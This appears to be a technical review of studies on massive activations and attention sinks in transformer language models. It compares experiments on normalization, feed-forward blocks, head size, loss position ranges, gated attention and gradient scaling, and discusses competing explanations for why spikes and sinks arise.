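Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on the tokens where they occur. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues went further and described attention sinks as one of two effects of massive activations. The other is the compression valley, a stretch of middle layers in which the token vectors lie mostly along a few directions. In their theory, a model mixes information between tokens in the early layers, computes with little mixing in the middle layers, where the massive activations are, and refines individual tokens in the late layers.

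Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue instead that spikes and sinks occur together because of how standard transformers normalize their vectors, and that training can produce either one without the other. Their paper also appeared at ICML 2026 as *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*. To test this, they changed one part of their seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model at a time and trained each version from scratch.

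### Changing the normalization

Llama-style models use pre-norm, which applies RMSNorm to the input of each block. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to the block's output, before it joins the residual stream. A variant normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side, so the values are computed from unnormalized vectors. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that bounds each channel separately.

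| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sinks were about as common as in the baseline or more so, while the spikes shrank by a factor of 7 to 40. Perplexity did not get worse.

Sandwich normalization limits spikes directly. RMSNorm scales every block output to a length of 64 before the learned gains are applied, so a block can add more than 64 to a channel only if its gains amplify the output. A channel could reach 520 only if more than eight blocks put their whole output into it, or if some gains were very large.

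However, a spike of 520 can still dominate a normalized vector. If the token's other channels have a combined length of 47, as they do for ordinary tokens in Llama 2 7B, the vector is only about 5 degrees from the pure spike direction. The sandwich model could still make its sinks in the usual way, with a nearly fixed key. With a spike of 92, the angle would be about 27 degrees, so the key would vary more. These angles are rough because the other channels may differ in size in the retrained models.

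Sun, Canziani and colleagues take the result for the query-and-key variant as confirmation that models generate spikes mainly to influence queries and keys. But training may have avoided spikes in this variant for another reason. A spike reaches the value matrix at full size, so unless the value matrix cancelled the spike, the spike token would pass a huge vector to every token that attends to it.

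DynamicTanh gives the strongest evidence for sinks without spikes. It computes

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. The function tanh never exceeds 1, so a very large value cannot push the other channels towards zero. Suppose one channel of a vector holds 153 and the other 4,095 hold 0.5. After RMSNorm, the large value makes up 96 percent of the vector's squared length. After DynamicTanh with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, it makes up 0.4 percent. The usual route from a spike to a nearly fixed key is therefore closed, yet this model had the highest sink ratio of the four. Attention also stayed concentrated in Owen and colleagues' smaller DynamicTanh models.

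### Other feed-forward blocks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether spikes need SwiGLU's quadratic amplification by replacing SwiGLU with three simpler designs. The first was the older two-matrix block with GeLU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. The second was a single matrix with no activation function. The third replaced all the feed-forward blocks with extra attention blocks.

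| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single matrix | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

All four models formed both spikes and sinks. A GeLU block's output grows only linearly for large inputs, yet its spikes were almost as large as SwiGLU's. Quadratic amplification therefore explains how Llama and Qwen models make spikes, but models can make them without it. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, SwiGLU and GeLU build most of the spike in one step, while the single matrix and the attention blocks build it up over many layers.

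In these models, the sink ratio was lowest with SwiGLU, which had the largest spikes, and highest in the attention-only model, which had the smallest. The GeLU model had many more sinks than the baseline but the same perplexity, which weakens the suggestion by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that the ratio reflects how well training went.

### Head size and the reverse separation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied head size and the number of heads one at a time, letting the total number of query and key entries change. With 32 heads, shrinking each head from 128 entries to 8 lowered the sink ratio from 46.0 to 4.1 percent and the largest activation from 3,818 to 291, while perplexity rose to 11.3. With 128 entries per head, cutting the number of heads from 32 to 8 lowered the sink ratio only to 37.1 percent.

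They conclude that head size matters most, and the comparison with normalization supports this. The model with tiny heads had a spike of 291 but hardly any sinks, while the variant with query-and-key normalization had a spike of only 92 and a sink ratio of 42.0 percent. Small spikes therefore don't explain why tiny heads lack sinks.

The opposite case, large spikes with few sinks, appeared when the training loss covered only a range of positions. A model normally learns from its prediction at every position, including those near the start that have little text before them. With the restricted loss, some models learned only from predictions with at least 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of context.

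| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When the loss excluded short contexts, the sink ratio fell to 13 percent or less, while the largest activation rose to as much as eleven times its baseline. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute sinks to short-range prediction. They observed that heads with a sink otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and they propose that these heads use the first token to reduce the influence of distant text. This explanation does not clearly predict the fall in the sink ratio, because a token at position 3,000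 has more distant text to ignore than one at position 30. They also do not explain why the largest activation grew so much.

Part of the drop may also come from the measurement, because the sink ratio is computed on sequences of only 64 tokens. The models in the last four rows were never trained on predictions at those positions, so their attention there may differ from their attention after 1,024 tokens. Measuring the ratio on long sequences would show whether these models lack sinks in general or only in short texts.

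### Gated attention

If heads use sinks to reduce their output on some tokens, a model with a direct way of doing this should not need sinks. Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed such a mechanism, gated attention. It multiplies a head's output $y_t$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector $x_t$:

$$\tilde y_t = \sigma(x_t W_g) \odot y_t$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026), the gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent in the original experiments, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use it.

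Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared gates that used the current token's vector with gates that were fixed after training, or that depended only on the token's position or its entry in the lookup table. They also varied whether the gate had a separate number for each channel, one for each head, or a single number for the token.

| Gate depends on | Gate values | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
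|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current vector | one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current vector | one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current vector | one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (fixed) | one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (fixed) | one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (fixed) | one for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position | not specified | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
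| Lookup-table entry | not specified | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only gates that responded to the current vector and could treat heads differently removed nearly all the sinks, and these gates also shrank the spikes about twentyfold. This fits the no-op explanation, in which a head takes less from the rest of the text when a token gives more attention to the spike tokens. The share of attention given to the spike tokens depends on both the token and the head, which explains why a fixed gate or a single gate for all heads cannot replace it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also argues that a head that is able to output nothing does not need a sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* cites an earlier study, *Systematic Outliers*, which found that attention outliers act as scaling factors that depend on the context.

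These results imply that the pair works mainly as a switch that turns a head down for a particular token in a particular context. The switch requires a sink but not a spike of a particular size. The gate that used the lookup-table entry and the single gate that used the current vector led to almost the same sink ratio, but the spikes were about six times larger with the lookup-table gate.

In a gated one-billion-parameter Qwen model, Kim and colleagues compared how the gate affects directions in the attention output that align closely with attention to sink tokens and directions that do not. The gate kept about 5 percent of the squared size of both groups, so by this measure it did not suppress the sink-aligned directions more than the others. After they rescaled all channels to the same spread, the sink-aligned directions kept 74 percent of their strength and the others 94.5 percent. They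 also showed that a gate weakens the gradients flowing back through attention to a sink, so it is unclear whether spikes shrink because the head no longer needs a sink or because the sink receives smaller gradients during training.

### Weakening the gradients that reach the sink

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, changed the gradients while leaving attention free to form sinks. In training, the gradient at a token's output shows how that output should change to lower the loss. Attention carries these gradients back to earlier tokens in the same proportions in which it carries values forward. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value of token $s$ is

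$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} A_{t,s}\, g_t$$

If the first token receives half the attention of each of 2,048 tokens, its shares total about 1,024, compared with an average of 1 per token. Its gradient is then about 1,000 times as long as a single $g_t$ if the gradients $g_t$ all point the same way, and about 23 times as long if they are unrelated.

Chen, Lin and Yao call the concentration of gradient at the first token a gradient sink. They compared the gradient at the first token's normalized vector with the average for the next 31 tokens. In their own models and in Llama, Qwen and GLM models with seven to nine billion parameters, the median ratio was typically between 10 and 100. Most of the excess gradient came through the values, and a smaller part came through the keys.

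Chen, Lin and Yao propose that spikes arise because they limit this gradient pressure through RMSNorm. If so, reducing the pressure by other means should shrink the spikes without removing the sinks. Their test, V-scale, replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

where each head learns its own constant $C$. The constant starts at the typical squared length of a value vector, so a typical value initially shrinks by half. Sink tokens usually have short values. If the squared length is a tenth of $C$, the factor is 0.09, and gradients at right angles to $v$ shrink by the same factor. Long values pass almost unchanged in both directions. Queries and keys do not pass through this step, so the heads can still form sinks.

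Chen, Lin and Yao trained Llama-style models with and without V-scale on the same data. In a model with about 300 million parameters, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks stayed strong and became slightly stronger in several layers, while the first token's residual-stream vector became clearly shorter. Most of this reduction came from the feed-forward blocks, which V-scale does not change directly. The same happened in a one-billion-parameter model. They plot the lengths of whole vectors and do not report the largest single activation.

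V-scale also changes the values that the model uses in its predictions, so a control experiment isolated the effect on gradients by keeping the original values in the forward computation and applying the V-scale factors only to the gradients. Spikes shrank about as much as with full V-scale, and sinks largely remained, so changing the gradients on the value path was enough to suppress the spikes.

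The one-billion-parameter model lost little ability with V-scale. Its perplexity on WikiText was 22.84 without V-scale and 22.83 with it. Accuracy rose from 51.4 to 56.3 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but fell by about one point on two other tests. On a task that requires finding one item among several similar ones in 2,048 tokens of text, accuracy rose from 65.0 to 71.6 percent. When Chen, Lin and Yao rounded activations to 8 bits with one fixed scale for all tokens, the standard model almost completely failed on such tasks, while the V-scale model kept much of its accuracy. We would expect this if V-scale had removed the extreme values.

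The experiment shows that gradients on the value path help produce spikes, but not that spikes exist to limit those gradients. The same gradients could instead train the feed-forward blocks to enlarge the spike, for example because a larger spike makes the first token's value shorter or more constant. Weakening the gradients would then shrink the spikes even if limiting gradients played no part in their growth. The theory also does not directly explain why an optimizer, which lowers the loss, would enlarge a vector to make its gradient smaller. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* points out that the bound sets only a minimum size, so it cannot predict when a spike stops growing.

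The models trained only on long contexts are harder to explain this way. They had few sinks by the reported measure, so little gradient should have accumulated at the first token, yet their spikes were the largest of all. It would explain the mismatch if these models form sinks only in long texts, which is another reason to measure them beyond 64 tokens.

### Spikes, sinks and the mixing of tokens

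*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that spikes and sinks both help prevent attention from mixing tokens too much. If every layer averages information across tokens, their vectors become more and more alike. In this account, sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while spikes reduce mixing between the sink token and the ordinary tokens.

Softmax makes a token's attention weights sum to 1. If a token gives 90 percent of its attention to the sink, only 10 percent remains for all the others, so little of their content reaches it. But the sink's content then has a weight of 90 percent. Unless something makes that content harmless, the head would copy the first word of the text into every later token.

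A spike can make an attention sink harmless because after normalization the token has nearly the same vector in every text. This fits an experiment by Chen, Lee and colleagues, who replaced the contribution of Llama 2 7B's spike tokens with stored averages and did almost no damage to the model.

We can also express the effect of the spike as a sensitivity. If the first token's residual-stream vector $h_s$ changes slightly, the part of the change that reaches the output of a later token through the value is

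$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial h_s} = A_{t,s}\,W_V\,J(h_s), \qquad \lVert J(h_s)\rVert \le \frac{\gamma_{\max}}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_s)}$$

where $W_V$ is the value matrix, $J$ is the derivative of RMSNorm and $\gamma_{\max}$ is its largest gain. The same matrices, transposed, carry the gradient from token $t$ back to $h_s$. A spike that makes later tokens less sensitive to the first token therefore also reduces the gradients that return to it. The mixing account and the gradient-sink account describe the same factor in the forward and the backward direction.

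This makes it hard to tell the accounts apart by experiment. The ICML paper reports that removing the sink token's value vector restores sinks even when massive activations are absent. In the mixing account, a sink without a value has no content to spread, so it needs no spike. But if the value is absent during training, no gradient returns through it either, so the gradient-sink account predicts the same result. The control by Chen, Lin and Yao is more informative because it left the forward values unchanged. The model still needed to limit mixing, yet the spikes shrank. Even this does not rule out the mixing account, because the control also weakened the signal that would train a model to limit mixing.

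The ICML paper also claims that its theory explains how learned keys and values, gates and normalization remove spikes while largely preserving sinks. The normalization experiments are consistent with this, and so are the results for a learned key and value if we count the extra slot, where attention moves, as the sink. Gates on the attention output don't fit the claim, because they removed nearly all the sinks in the experiments of both Qiu and colleagues and Sun, Canziani and colleagues. The claim would be more plausible for changes that act on the values, such as V-scale.

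The GPT-2 test with an extra key and value fixed at zero was inconclusive, but it is also slight evidence against the mixing account. Heads could attend to the extra slot without mixing in any content, yet the spikes still formed.

### The route without spikes

The two readings are compatible if we distinguish a finished model from one in training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' removal experiment on Llama 3 8B showed that sinks depend on the spike in a standard trained model. Models that never develop large spikes during training can still form sinks. Spikes are therefore the usual way pre-norm models form sinks, but not the only way.

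Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the DynamicTanh model still uses the first token as a stable reference point. They attribute this to "alternative strategies" but do not identify them.

Yona and colleagues found a linear boundary in Llama 2 7B that separates first tokens from all others before the massive activation forms. A key matrix could use this boundary to give every first token a similar key without any extreme value. Shi and colleagues saw a sink in Qwen3 4B just before the massive activation forms, which suggests that a trained model can have a sink without one for at least one layer.

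Measuring the first token's key across many texts in the DynamicTanh model would be a direct test. If the key is nearly constant, the model produces the usual kind of key by a different mechanism. If it varies, attention must single out the first token in some other way. The length of the first token's value vector would also show whether the head still uses the sink to output almost nothing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report neither measurement.
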